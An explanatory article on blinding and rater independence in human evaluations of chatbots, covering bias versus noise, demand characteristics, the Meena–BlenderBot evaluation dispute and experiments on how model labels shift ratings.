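# Blinding and Rater Independence in Human Evaluations of Chatbots

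## What does it mean for a chatbot evaluation to be blind and its raters independent?

In a human evaluation of a chatbot, people talk to the chatbot or read its replies, then score its performance. Companies run these studies to decide whether a new model beats the old one or a competitor's, and researchers run them to support claims in papers. A study is blind if its participants do not know which model wrote the replies. Its raters are independent if they have no stake in the result and no tie to the people who built the model. Blinding and independence guard against different errors, and a study can easily have one without the other.

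People still rate chatbots because automatic scoring has never quite replaced them. A program can check an answer in arithmetic, but "I had a rotten day" has many good replies, and most of them share hardly a word. Researchers used to score chatbots by word overlap with a reference reply, but *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) pointed to evidence that such scores track human judgement only very weakly. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of real text, did better in one prominent case. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, found a close fit between perplexity and human scores across versions of Meena (R² of 0.93). But perplexity doesn't measure the replies themselves. Smith and colleagues noted that changing how a model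 picks its words can change human scores dramatically while perplexity barely moves.

Those models date from 2020 to 2022, and language models are now good enough to act as judges. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score work that people had produced with a chatbot's help, but still used human ratings as the standard for assessing its scores. GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.30, about as well as the human raters correlated with one another.

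### Who does what, and in what format

A chatbot evaluation has three roles. The conversation partner chats with the bot, producing the transcript. The rater judges single replies or the whole conversation. The experimenter recruits both, writes their instructions and analyzes the results. Often one person is both partner and rater. Many studies hire crowdworkers for this job, who take paid tasks through an online platform and have no tie to the developer.

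Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, mostly kept the roles apart. A team led from Google DeepMind had trained a model to conduct a first psychiatric interview and wanted to know whether the training had helped. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients and chatted with both the trained and the untrained version. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists then scored the 120 transcripts. Neither group knew which version was which, and that is what the team meant by "double-blind". (The role-players also filled in questionnaires about each chat, so they were raters as well.)

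Experimenters can hide a chatbot's identity from people in one role, such as rating replies, but not in another, such as collecting them. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant put 62 questions to ten models, saved the 620 replies, and then scored them with the models' names removed. Participants therefore knew which model wrote a reply when they collected it but not when they rated it, unless the reply was striking enough to remember. Adiwardana and colleagues instead gave the roles to different people, with company volunteers holding some of the conversations and crowdworkers scoring them, an arrangement that drew an objection in 2020.

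Experimenters can be blind too. When deciding which participants to exclude for careless work, an experimenter who knows each participant's condition could unintentionally exclude those with inconvenient results. Morabito and colleagues removed and replaced ten participants, making those decisions without seeing the conditions and before analysing any results. Schmidgall and colleagues chose their main measure of success before they learned which transcripts belonged to which model.

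Studies also differ in what the rater looks at. In a static evaluation, raters judge replies to fixed contexts written beforehand. For their study of Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues compiled 1,477 contexts, some as short as "How are you?", and asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and was specific to the context. In an interactive evaluation, people chat freely with the bot and somebody judges its replies. In the Meena study, these chats lasted 14 to 28 turns and could be about anything. A static evaluation gives every model the same test, though the result depends on who picked the contexts. An interactive evaluation is closer to real use, but the conversations differ from model to model.

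Scores usually take one of two forms. A Likert rating is a number on a fixed scale, given in answer to a question such as "How engaging was this conversation, from 1 to 5?" A pairwise comparison shows the rater two replies or conversations and asks which is better. Smith and colleagues, for example, asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Pairwise comparison is appealing because people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at placing one on an absolute scale, and because one person's 3 may be another's 4. But when Smith and colleagues compared five methods, none was best in every case.

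Either form of score can be used in either kind of evaluation. In *EmoStance* (2026), 20 annotators made 800 static pairwise judgements, each time reading one dialogue and two possible replies without system names. In *HAL* (2026), participants chatted with two bots side by side, in random order, and picked the one that seemed more human.

### Blinding without independence, and the reverse

Blinding concerns what a rater knows, while independence concerns the rater's interests and obligations. A rater who is not independent is an insider, such as an employee of the developer, a member of the research team, or someone close to either. Both insiders and independent raters can be blind or informed, and all four combinations occur in practice. Evaluation by informed insiders is probably the most common. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how in-house experts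 spend considerable time with each new model before launch, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks".

| | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | The 15 psychiatrists who scored coded transcripts for Schmidgall and colleagues | Five members of Morabito and colleagues' own lab, who scored finished work without knowing which model had helped to make it |
| **Informed** | The 162 crowdworkers whom Morabito and colleagues told, truly or falsely, which model they were using | OpenAI's employees, trying out a new model that they know to be the company's own |

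The psychiatrists come close to the ideal. Schmidgall and colleagues excluded anyone who had worked on the system. They also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years, because such people might expect a particular result. The psychiatrists did take a consulting fee, but experimenters pay nearly all outside raters, so "no tie" has to mean no tie beyond the fee. A flat fee at least gives a rater no reason to prefer one model.

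The lab members had built neither of the model families under test, so any stake they had was in the study's hypothesis. They knew the study's general aims, but not which model had been used for a given piece of work or what the user had heard about that model. An employee of OpenAI or Google who scored unlabelled transcripts would belong in the same cell of the table, but would have more at stake.

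The crowdworkers were independent, but what they had been told about the models still influenced their opinions. Two thirds of them read a description of a stronger or weaker model than the one that answered them. Morabito and colleagues found that the group told to expect a stronger model thought better of its models than the group told to expect a weaker one, and that using the models for three tasks narrowed the gap but did not close it.

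A blind comparison of chatbots hides the models' names but does not require pretending that a bot is a person. The Turing test does require that pretence, because its judge tries to tell a machine from a human. Adiwardana and colleagues told their judges beforehand that they would be talking to an experimental chatbot, partly so that nobody would spend the conversation trying to work out whether it was one. The psychiatrists likewise knew that they were comparing two conversational AI systems, but not which was which or which one the team hoped would win. The complaint that blinding deceives participants is therefore mostly wrong. The study in the table that did deceive people was the one with informed raters, where the experimenters needed false labels to measure the effect of a label.

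Blinding can also fail even when everyone follows the procedure. An identity leak is anything in the replies or the interface that lets a blinded person work out which model is responding. Schmidgall and colleagues replaced names with random codes and gave every transcript the same punctuation and layout, but they could not hide that the trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview and the untrained one 8. A psychiatrist who read several transcripts could have sorted them into two groups by length, but would still have had to guess which group came from the new model. The team separately tested whether length correlated with the scores.

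### Noise, bias and what each safeguard removes

Raters disagree, and much of the disagreement is noise: one person is tired, another dislikes exclamation marks. Noise pushes scores up about as often as down, so it shrinks as raters are added. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, includes a worked case from an earlier collection of rated drawings. Two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39. If one rater's reliability is r, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters as

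kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which for eight raters comes to 0.84. Rankings settle down in the same way. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large pairwise study of speech systems, about 200 raters were enough to put five systems in a stable order.

Bias is an error that leans the same way in rater after rater, and averaging preserves it. Take two chatbots that deserve exactly the same score, and suppose that raters who know which one is new give it an extra 0.3 points. Suppose too that each rater's difference between the two bots scatters around that figure with a standard deviation of 1. (The numbers are invented.) With 25 raters, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, and a careful experimenter would announce nothing. With 400 raters it runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and the experimenter announces a clear win that does not exist. The expected squared error of an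 average is

bias² + variance / number of raters,

and only the second part falls as the study grows. Here the first part is 0.09, which is also the error of an unbiased study with about 11 raters. An unlimited supply of biased raters would be worth 11 unbiased ones.

Survey researchers know this problem well, and *Missing data as data* describes the same calculation, called effective sample size. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with the official count of adults who had received a first dose. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, and the one with 2,700 by 14%. The bias in those surveys came from who answered, which is not the problem with chatbot raters, but the same calculation applies.

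For a chatbot study it helps to write the score as a sum:

**observed rating = reply quality + label effect + loyalty effect + noise**

Reply quality here means the average score that a large group of blind raters with no stake in the outcome would give. This definition doesn't assume a correct answer, because people can reasonably prefer different replies (the *EmoStance* judgements, for instance, count only as evidence of preference). The label effect is the change in a rating caused by what the rater believes the reply came from, with the reply held fixed. The loyalty effect is any further change caused by the rater's stake in the outcome.

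Statisticians have more refined versions of this sum. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies Rasch measurement, which splits a rating into contributions from the thing rated, the question asked and the severity of the rater, all on one scale. Plain addition is cruder but is enough to show what each safeguard does.

Blinding the rater removes the label effect. It also removes most of the loyalty effect, because an employee who cannot tell which transcript is the company's cannot favor it. Using independent raters removes the loyalty effect but does not change the label effect, as the 162 crowdworkers showed. Adding raters only reduces noise.

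There are two reasons to use independent raters even in a properly blinded study. First, blinding can fail, and when it does, insiders have a motive to act on what they learn, while outsiders mostly do not. Second, blinding cannot remove a rater's taste. People who spent a year deciding how a model should sound may like that sound even when they don't know which model produced it.

If the conversation partner knows which model they are talking to, that knowledge may change what they type, and so what the bot replies. Blinding the rater cannot remove this effect, because it is already in the transcript, where it looks like a difference in reply quality.

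### Demand characteristics

Raters who have no tie to the developer may still want to please the experimenter. The psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues in a study that reveal what result the experimenter hopes for. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, try to work out what it is about, and then behave as a "good subject" would, largely without being aware of it.

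His illustrations are informal, with three or four people to a group. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. Other volunteers started on a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and the experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours.

The cues can come from the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner or the procedure itself. Orne's example of a cue from the procedure is a test given twice with some treatment in between, from which any participant can guess that a change is expected. A study that always shows the old chatbot before the new one has the same flaw, and researchers usually fix it by randomising the order. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) found that people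 were about 2.5 times more likely to favour the product they believed was the interviewer's own, even though the alternative was identical.

Orne thought that no experiment could be free of such cues, because people who know that a study has a purpose will always guess at it. He also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because participants who notice what the experimenter wants may overcompensate in trying to be fair. An experimenter therefore cannot simply estimate the bias and subtract it, as even its direction is uncertain. With blinding, a rater may still be sure that the experimenter hopes the new model will win, but cannot favor it without knowing which one it is. Schmidgall and colleagues also kept the hypothesis from their transcript raters, so a psychiatrist who did sort the interviews into long and short would still have had to guess which kind the team was hoping for.

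## What was wrong with the employee-run conversations with Google's Meena?

Google announced Meena in January 2020 with a score of 79% on a new measure of conversation. People scored 86%, and the best of four rival chatbots scored 56%. Three months later, researchers at Facebook, who had built a competing chatbot, objected that Google employees had held the conversations with Meena and had known which bot they were talking to. This was true of the transcripts Google published, but it is much less clear that it was true of the conversations behind the 79% score. The Facebook researchers also relied on those published transcripts for their own comparison with Meena.

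### How the score works

Google's measure is the sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA. For each reply, a rater first decides whether it makes sense in context, and answers no if anything seems confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If the reply does make sense, the rater decides whether it is also specific to the context. Adiwardana and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I love tennis". The reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, so it is not specific, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific. The score is then

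SSA = (percentage of replies that are sensible + percentage that are specific) / 2.

Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, got 72% for sensibleness and 40% for specificity, and so 56% overall.

The second question is meant to lower the scores of bots that give only safe, vague replies. To show why it was needed, the team built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". In a static evaluation, raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT, a far better chatbot. But none of the trivial bot's replies was specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

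The headline figures come from the interactive evaluation, in most cases from about 100 conversations per bot. They cover two versions of Meena. The base version is the trained model on its own. For the full version, the team changed how the model picked its words and added a rule against replies that repeated an earlier turn.

| Who was being scored | Who held the conversations | SSA |
|---|---|---|
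| People, talking to each other | 21 volunteers from inside Google | 86% |
| Meena, full version | Unclear | 79% |
| Meena, base version | Crowdworkers | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 43 volunteers from inside Google | 56% |
| Cleverbot | Crowdworkers | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Crowdworkers | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 29 volunteers from inside Google | 31% |

### Which conversations produced the 79%?

The Meena paper's standard procedure was for crowdworkers to chat with a bot and label its replies themselves. For Mitsuku and XiaoIce (a Chinese chatbot from Microsoft), "internal company volunteers" chatted with the bots on the web instead, because the team was using Mitsuku's free website and XiaoIce had no public programming interface. Volunteers also supplied the conversations between people. Five crowdworkers who had taken no part in these chats then labelled each turn, and the majority label was used.

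On this account, company volunteers talked to rival chatbots and to one another, and crowdworkers talked to Meena. But in the paper's first appendix, Adiwardana and colleagues say that company volunteers also held the published Meena conversations. They identify the bot as the full version and put the 79% next to its name. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 79% came from those conversations or from a separate set held by crowdworkers.

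Crowdworkers seem more likely than volunteers to have held the conversations with Meena. The team describes evaluating Cleverbot and DialoGPT with the same crowdsourcing setup as Meena, and it gives the number of volunteers for the other three sets of conversations but not for Meena's. It also ran seven interactive evaluations of the base version, which at 100 conversations each would have been a lot to ask of volunteers. None of this is conclusive, because the full version may have been evaluated differently.

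Google's announcement of Meena, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), described the chats with all five bots as crowdsourced, which contradicts the Meena paper's account of the Mitsuku and XiaoIce chats. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, also misread the paper and mistook the published Meena logs they analysed for conversations with crowdworkers.

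### Facebook's objection

According to Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2021), the employees who talked with Meena were not blind to the model, since the logs contain phrases such as "Hi Meena!". This objection takes up one sentence of *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, the paper that introduced Facebook's chatbot, BlenderBot. The researchers also complain that Google had not released the model, the contexts for its static evaluation or the exact wording of its questions to raters.

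That sentence makes two complaints, one about independence and one about blinding. The greeting is good evidence that the partners who typed it weren't blinded, though it appears in none of the ten Meena logs printed in Google's paper. In one of those logs, the partner asks the bot's name and it answers "Kimberly". Neither complaint is about the raters, who were crowdworkers. If the employees' knowledge or loyalty skewed the results, it did so through what they typed.

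The published logs show little sign that employees stuck to easy topics to help the company's bot do well, or that engineers curious about its limits set traps. Two annotators working for Doğruöz and Skantze sorted the first 50 Meena conversations by type and agreed that 44 were mainly small talk. Only two looked like a Turing test. The annotators also classed 49 of the first 50 conversations between people as small talk, so the volunteers seem to have talked about much the same things with Meena as with each other. Small talk is an easy test for a chatbot, but it is what people produce when the only instruction is to chat.

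In places, the volunteers' chats with the rival bots show insiders bringing in their professional knowledge. One of Mitsuku's partners mentioned the city where its maker is based, and another told the bot that they were a computer scientist and that its rules didn't seem to work very well. One of XiaoIce's partners asked whether it liked Microsoft, and then whether it liked Google. Another told XiaoIce, in Chinese, that its model was no good. Meena's partners were sometimes kinder, and one wrote "you're the best!". These are only a handful of remarks from the ten logs printed for each bot, and the criticism of XiaoIce's model came after a run of replies that made no sense.

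If insiders were harder on Mitsuku and XiaoIce than crowdworkers would have been, those two scores are too low and Meena's lead over them is too large. Facebook didn't make this argument, though it fits the methods section better than the one it did make. Harsher treatment by insiders would not explain much of the lead, however. Cleverbot talked with crowdworkers and also scored 56%. XiaoIce had more serious handicaps. Most of the volunteers shared one account and could not reset the bot between conversations, and its developers told Google that both problems hurt its performance.

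### Google's check on XiaoIce

Adiwardana and colleagues compared insiders with crowdworkers as raters once. Crowdworkers had labelled 1,173 of XiaoIce's replies, giving it a score of 31%. Four company volunteers, all native Mandarin speakers, then labelled 247 of the replies, from 25 conversations, without knowing the crowdworkers' results. Their labels gave a score of 36%. Sensibleness was 53%, compared with 45% from the crowdworkers, and specificity was 19%, compared with 17%.

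The insiders rated a competitor's product slightly more generously than the outsiders did, the opposite of what you would expect from loyalty to Google. This is mildly reassuring, but four raters are very few, and the comparison is between a sample of the conversations and the whole collection. The volunteers' 53% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way even if every reply were independent, and replies from the same conversation are not.

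The check also doesn't address Facebook's point, because volunteers held all of the XiaoIce conversations, whoever labelled them. It therefore doesn't measure what employees do as conversation partners. XiaoIce also wasn't their employer's bot. A more useful test would have had employees and crowdworkers label the same Meena replies, but the paper reports no such test.

### Facebook's own comparison

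Facebook wanted to compare BlenderBot with Meena but had no access to the model, so it used Meena's published conversation logs. There were roughly 100 of these, according to Meta's announcement, *State of the art open source chatbot*. Google had said that it might release Meena in the following months, but Doğruöz and Skantze still could not test it in 2022. For BlenderBot, Facebook had crowdworkers hold 100 conversations with each version. Crowdworkers then compared the conversations in pairs, using a method called ACUTE-Eval.

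Raters chose BlenderBot over Meena by 75% to 25% when asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation (engagingness), and by 65% to 35% when asked which speaker sounded more human (humanness). The announcement gave the humanness figure as 67%, and Fortune's *Facebook creates the most human chatbot yet* (2020) reported that Blender "blew Meena out of the water".

Crowdworkers had talked to BlenderBot, while Google employees had talked to Meena. The two sets of transcripts therefore differ in their human partners as well as their bots, and a rater's preference could come from either difference. Roller and colleagues describe their crowdworkers as unbiased, which they probably were as raters, but that doesn't remove this confound.

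Google employees may be better conversation partners than crowdworkers. When Facebook compared conversations between two people, raters preferred the employees' chats to the crowdworkers' by 56% to 44% on engagingness and 59% to 41% on humanness. The longer preprint of the BlenderBot paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), suggests that this is because colleagues have something in common and perhaps know each other. If the employees were also better partners for Meena, they improved its transcripts, and BlenderBot's true lead is larger than the measured one.

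But sharing a workplace does not help much in talking to a bot, and the employees put little effort into their conversations. Their messages to Meena averaged 8.2 tokens (words or pieces of words), while crowdworkers' messages to BlenderBot averaged 16.3. Part of the gap arose because people tend to match the length of the messages they get. Yet when Facebook ran a version of BlenderBot with replies as short as Meena's, crowdworkers' messages still averaged 11.3 tokens. Roller and colleagues treat longer messages as a sign of interest. The employees' short messages may well have made Meena's transcripts duller, in which case BlenderBot's lead is partly an artefact.

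Both companies also removed conversations. Google took out a few that it considered potentially sensitive, which makes Meena look better if it had behaved badly in them. Facebook ran a safety classifier over what its crowdworkers had typed and dropped the conversations that it flagged, according to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, so raters didn't see how BlenderBot responded to its most provocative partners. Meena also had a filter to block toxic replies, while BlenderBot ran without one. These differences don't all favor the same chatbot, and probably none of them is large.

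Facebook's paper allows a rough guess at how much the choice of partners could matter in total. BlenderBot got 49% of the votes on engagingness against the employees' conversations with each other, and 56% against crowdworkers' conversations with each other. Changing the people on the human side moved the result by 7 points. The guess is rough because neither difference was statistically significant, and because the crowdworkers' chats came from an older dataset in which one speaker could choose lines suggested by a bot. Still, turning a 75% win into a tie would take an effect several times that size.

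Reply length had a much larger influence. Facebook had forced BlenderBot to write at least 20 tokens per reply, so its replies averaged 21.3 tokens, compared with 10.4 for Meena's. Without the minimum, the same model averaged 9.5 tokens and roughly tied with Meena, at 50% to 50% on engagingness and 46% to 54% on humanness. Crowdworkers held the conversations with both versions of BlenderBot, so the difference in partners cannot explain the jump from 50% to 75% on engagingness. It remains unknown whether the short-reply version was Meena's equal, because the employees may have made Meena look better or worse than crowdworkers would have.

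The 75% was also the highest engagingness result among the nine versions of its models that Facebook compared with Meena, and the highest of nine results is usually slightly above the model's true rate.

One comparison in the paper does hold the type of partner constant. Raters compared Meena's logs with conversations between people, both of which came from Google's volunteers, and preferred the people by 72% to 28%. From the SSA scores alone, 79% for Meena and 86% for people, a reader would have expected a closer result.

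### Did the raters see the names?

Facebook's raters may not have been fully blind either. The appendices to the BlenderBot paper cover the rating method and results in detail, including the exact questions, but Roller and colleagues do not mention removing names from the transcripts. If "Hi Meena!" was still there, a rater who saw one of those logs could read the bot's name in the first line.

Greeting Meena by name probably did little harm, because few crowdworkers would have heard of it in the spring of 2020. A rater who recognized the name could have worked out that the other bot was the challenger. The greeting might also have directly affected answers to the humanness question, but it is hard to guess in which direction, since people greet both friends and voice assistants by name.

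Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021), an outside team from two American universities, repeated the rating in *LEGOEval*, a paper about software for running such studies. They collected 114 judgements comparing BlenderBot with Meena. Raters preferred BlenderBot by 72% to 28% on engagingness and 68% to 32% on humanness, so Facebook's result was not peculiar to its own raters. But Meena was still unreleased, so the team could not collect new conversations with it, and having new raters judge the old conversations could not correct for who had held them. Later work treated the ranking as settled. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), for example, left Meena out of its comparisons because BlenderBot had already beaten it.

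### How far the objection reaches

Google also ran a static evaluation, which involved no conversation partners. The base version of Meena scored about 72% in this evaluation, while DialoGPT scored 51% and Cleverbot 44%. Meena's score was about the same in the interactive evaluation. The static evaluation had a different weakness, since Google's team compiled the contexts, but Meena's lead of more than 20 points over those two bots doesn't depend on the employee-run conversations.

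The comparison with people is more open to criticism, though perhaps not in the way Facebook had in mind. The 86% that Adiwardana and colleagues call the score of an average human came from Google employees talking to each other, and Facebook's raters found such conversations better than those of crowdworkers. If chatty colleagues score higher than average people would, the benchmark was too high, and using employees made Meena look further from human than it was.

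Facebook's objection shows that the published Meena conversations were neither blind nor independent, so comparing them with another bot's conversations also compares two groups of people. But it doesn't show that employees inflated Meena's score, and neither company tested this by having both employees and crowdworkers talk to the same bot. If the 79% came from crowdworkers' conversations, as seems likely, the objection weakens Facebook's 75% more than it weakens Google's score.

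## How much does a label alone change what people think of a reply?

When Facebook's researchers complained that Meena's conversation partners knew which bot they were talking to, they assumed that knowing makes a difference. Experimenters can test this by giving people the same product under different descriptions, so any difference in ratings must come from the description. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, the label shifts ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation or less, and some teams find no shift at all. Hardly any of these experiments use the names of real models, which are the labels that matter most when people compare chatbots.

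### Two identical chatbots, one of them "new"

People often evaluate a chatbot to find out whether a new version is better than the old one. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, measured the effect of the word "new" by itself. They gave 48 people four pairs of products: mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as color and font, and in whether they were labeled "old" or "new". The team varied which version had which label and which one people tried first, so that a preference for a color would not be mistaken for a preference for novelty.

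Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version. This was the highest share among the four products, and the share for chatbots may have been lower. In a group of 48, 77% is 37 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 87%. The highest of four results is also usually a little higher than the true share.

Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other one. This is the easiest of the chatbot figures to misread, because some participants may have preferred the "old" chatbot, and a gap of this kind would appear even without labels. As an invented example, suppose a person's ratings of two identical chatbots differ only by chance, each varying around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the person prefers whichever one they rated higher. The preferred chatbot will be ahead by 0.56 points on average, or about 15%. The search engine results are a cleaner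 measure because they compare labels directly, and there the word "new" raised ratings by up to 7.1%.

A label could win 77% of the choices while raising ratings by 7% at most because a person choosing between two identical things has little else to go on, so even a slight preference can settle the choice. Two real chatbots give different replies, and those differences also affect the choice, so the 77% is a poor guide to how many votes a new model would gain from being known to be new. People may also have guessed from the label which version the researchers had built, and Dell and colleagues found that people tend to favor what they believe is the experimenter's own product.

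### The same text, credited to a person or to an AI

The most studied labels on text are "written by a human" and "written by AI". However, a rater comparing two chatbots never chooses between human and AI text, since both replies come from AI.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) came closest to the format of a chatbot comparison because it used pairs and included a blind group. Its 556 participants each read five pairs of passages retelling the same anecdote in a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. In each pair, one passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4, and participants picked the one that better matched the style.

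| What participants saw | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| True labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

True labels lowered GPT-4's score by 7.5 points, and crediting its passages to Queneau raised it by 6.2. GPT-4 won the blind comparison and roughly tied the labelled one, so the two results would lead a reader to different conclusions about the same texts. Prestige may explain part of the shift, because one label named a celebrated author and the other named software. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with plainer labels, but they tested those only on AI judges.

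*How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, a news item from HSE, a Russian university, describes a similar reversal. Readers tended to prefer AI answers to real questions until they learned who had written them, and the bias against AI was especially strong among software developers. The item doesn't give the sample size or the size of the shift, so it is weak evidence.

The shifts look smaller when people score one text at a time. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to rate their trust in answers to health questions. Professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and the team attached true and false labels to both kinds. Answers labeled as human averaged 3.80 out of 5, and those labeled as AI averaged 3.67. The real author mattered more than the label, as GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.85 and the professionals' averaged 3.62.

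*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on relationship advice written by either people or GPT-4. In the first, with 641 participants, advice labelled as human scored about 0.17 points higher for quality on a five-point scale than advice labelled as AI. The difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. The labels were also easy to miss, and the team excluded nearly a third of the original participants because they could not recall what they had read about who wrote the advice.

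In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the team repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. The gap was 0.31 points (3.91 against 3.60), which was statistically significant. The increase from 0.17 could be chance, but it is plausible that labels have more effect when people keep seeing them. A chat window that shows the model's name throughout is more like the second experiment than the first. Even with the repeated label, who actually wrote the advice made about twice as much difference as the label did, and participants again preferred GPT-4's advice.

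### Labels that changed nothing

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on short fiction. About 250 readers gave stories an average rating of 4.72 when the label credited a person, 4.52 when it credited an AI and 4.37 when there was no label. The low rating for unlabelled stories is odd, because a simple prejudice against AI would have put them above the AI-labelled ones. But the study was too small to settle much. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference of 0.20 between the human and AI labels has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the effect could be as large as the one in the second relationship-advice experiment.

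A much larger study, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), found that labels saying who wrote a message had no significant effect on how far it moved people's attitudes. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its origin. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and 92.0% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

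A person can be persuaded by a message and still think poorly of whoever wrote it, so persuasion and ratings need to be measured separately. Gallegos and colleagues also asked participants to rate the message's accuracy, and the labels made no significant difference there either. The wording of the labels may be the reason. According to the preprint, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), one label attributed the message to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and the other to a human "policy expert". Both labels described the source as an expert, so neither gave participants much reason to expect a worse message.

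*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a label in live conversation. A chatbot argued for a policy, with or without a notice that it was an AI, and 97.8% of those who saw the notice remembered it. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the notice and 12.6 without. An equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is too small to matter, ruled out an effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points. Any effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot was smaller than 5.2 points out of 100. This is stronger evidence that the label had little effect than a statistically insignificant difference alone would be. However, people chatting with a bot can often guess what it is, so they may have learned nothing new from the notice. In the same study, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

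### The same chatbot under a different name

The most direct test for chatbot evaluation would be to show human raters identical replies and vary only the name of the real model each reply is attributed to. Such experiments seem to be very rare. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) studied how model names affect ratings of blog posts, but its raters were AI models. Two 2026 experiments with human participants come close to this test.

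Morabito and colleagues showed each crowdworker a page that described their model, truly or falsely, using real names from the GPT and Claude families. A person using GPT-3.5, for example, might have read about GPT-5. Before trying the model, people whose page oversold it rated it 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness and ease of use, compared with 3.96 from people whose page undersold it. For intelligence, the scores were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. These gaps are larger than most of those between human and AI labels, but they only measure what people expected of the model.

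According to one sentence in the paper's account of its procedure, participants answered the first questionnaire before they saw the page about the model. If that were right, the description could not have caused the gap in perceived intelligence. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the questionnaire as coming after the page, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand studies.

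The gap narrowed with use, but this is hard to interpret because the two groups used different models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so the oversold participants had weaker models on average. Some of the narrowing may come from people noticing this difference. The remaining gap probably understates the effect of the description, because the people giving higher ratings had the weaker models. The page also listed a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, so the effect comes from everything on the page, and a name alone might have a smaller effect.

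In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), all 403 American participants debated with GPT-4o, but some were told it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Before the debate, participants trusted the "Chinese" model's good intentions and integrity less, but trusted its competence equally. The debate moved both groups toward the model's position by similar amounts, and afterwards they didn't differ significantly in how objective they thought it had been. Because the names were invented, the experiment measured reactions to a country, not to a company people already knew.

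In both experiments, each person used and rated a chatbot under a single name. The contrast could make names matter more when a rater compares two named chatbots side by side. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues labelled identical Airbnb host profiles as written by a person or by an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

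### How does this compare with medicine?

Medical researchers have measured the same problem for longer. In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same patients but only one knows who received the treatment, so a consistent difference between their judgements comes from that knowledge. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* summarises the results. When assessors scored a subjective outcome on a scale, those who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). When the outcome was a yes-or-no judgement, the odds ratios from those who knew were 36% more favorable to the treatment on average (interval 4% to 57%).

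These intervals are wide, and *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates the evidence on yes-or-no outcomes from such trials as only moderately certain. It rates comparisons between trials with and without blinded assessors as less reliable, because those trials can differ in many other ways.

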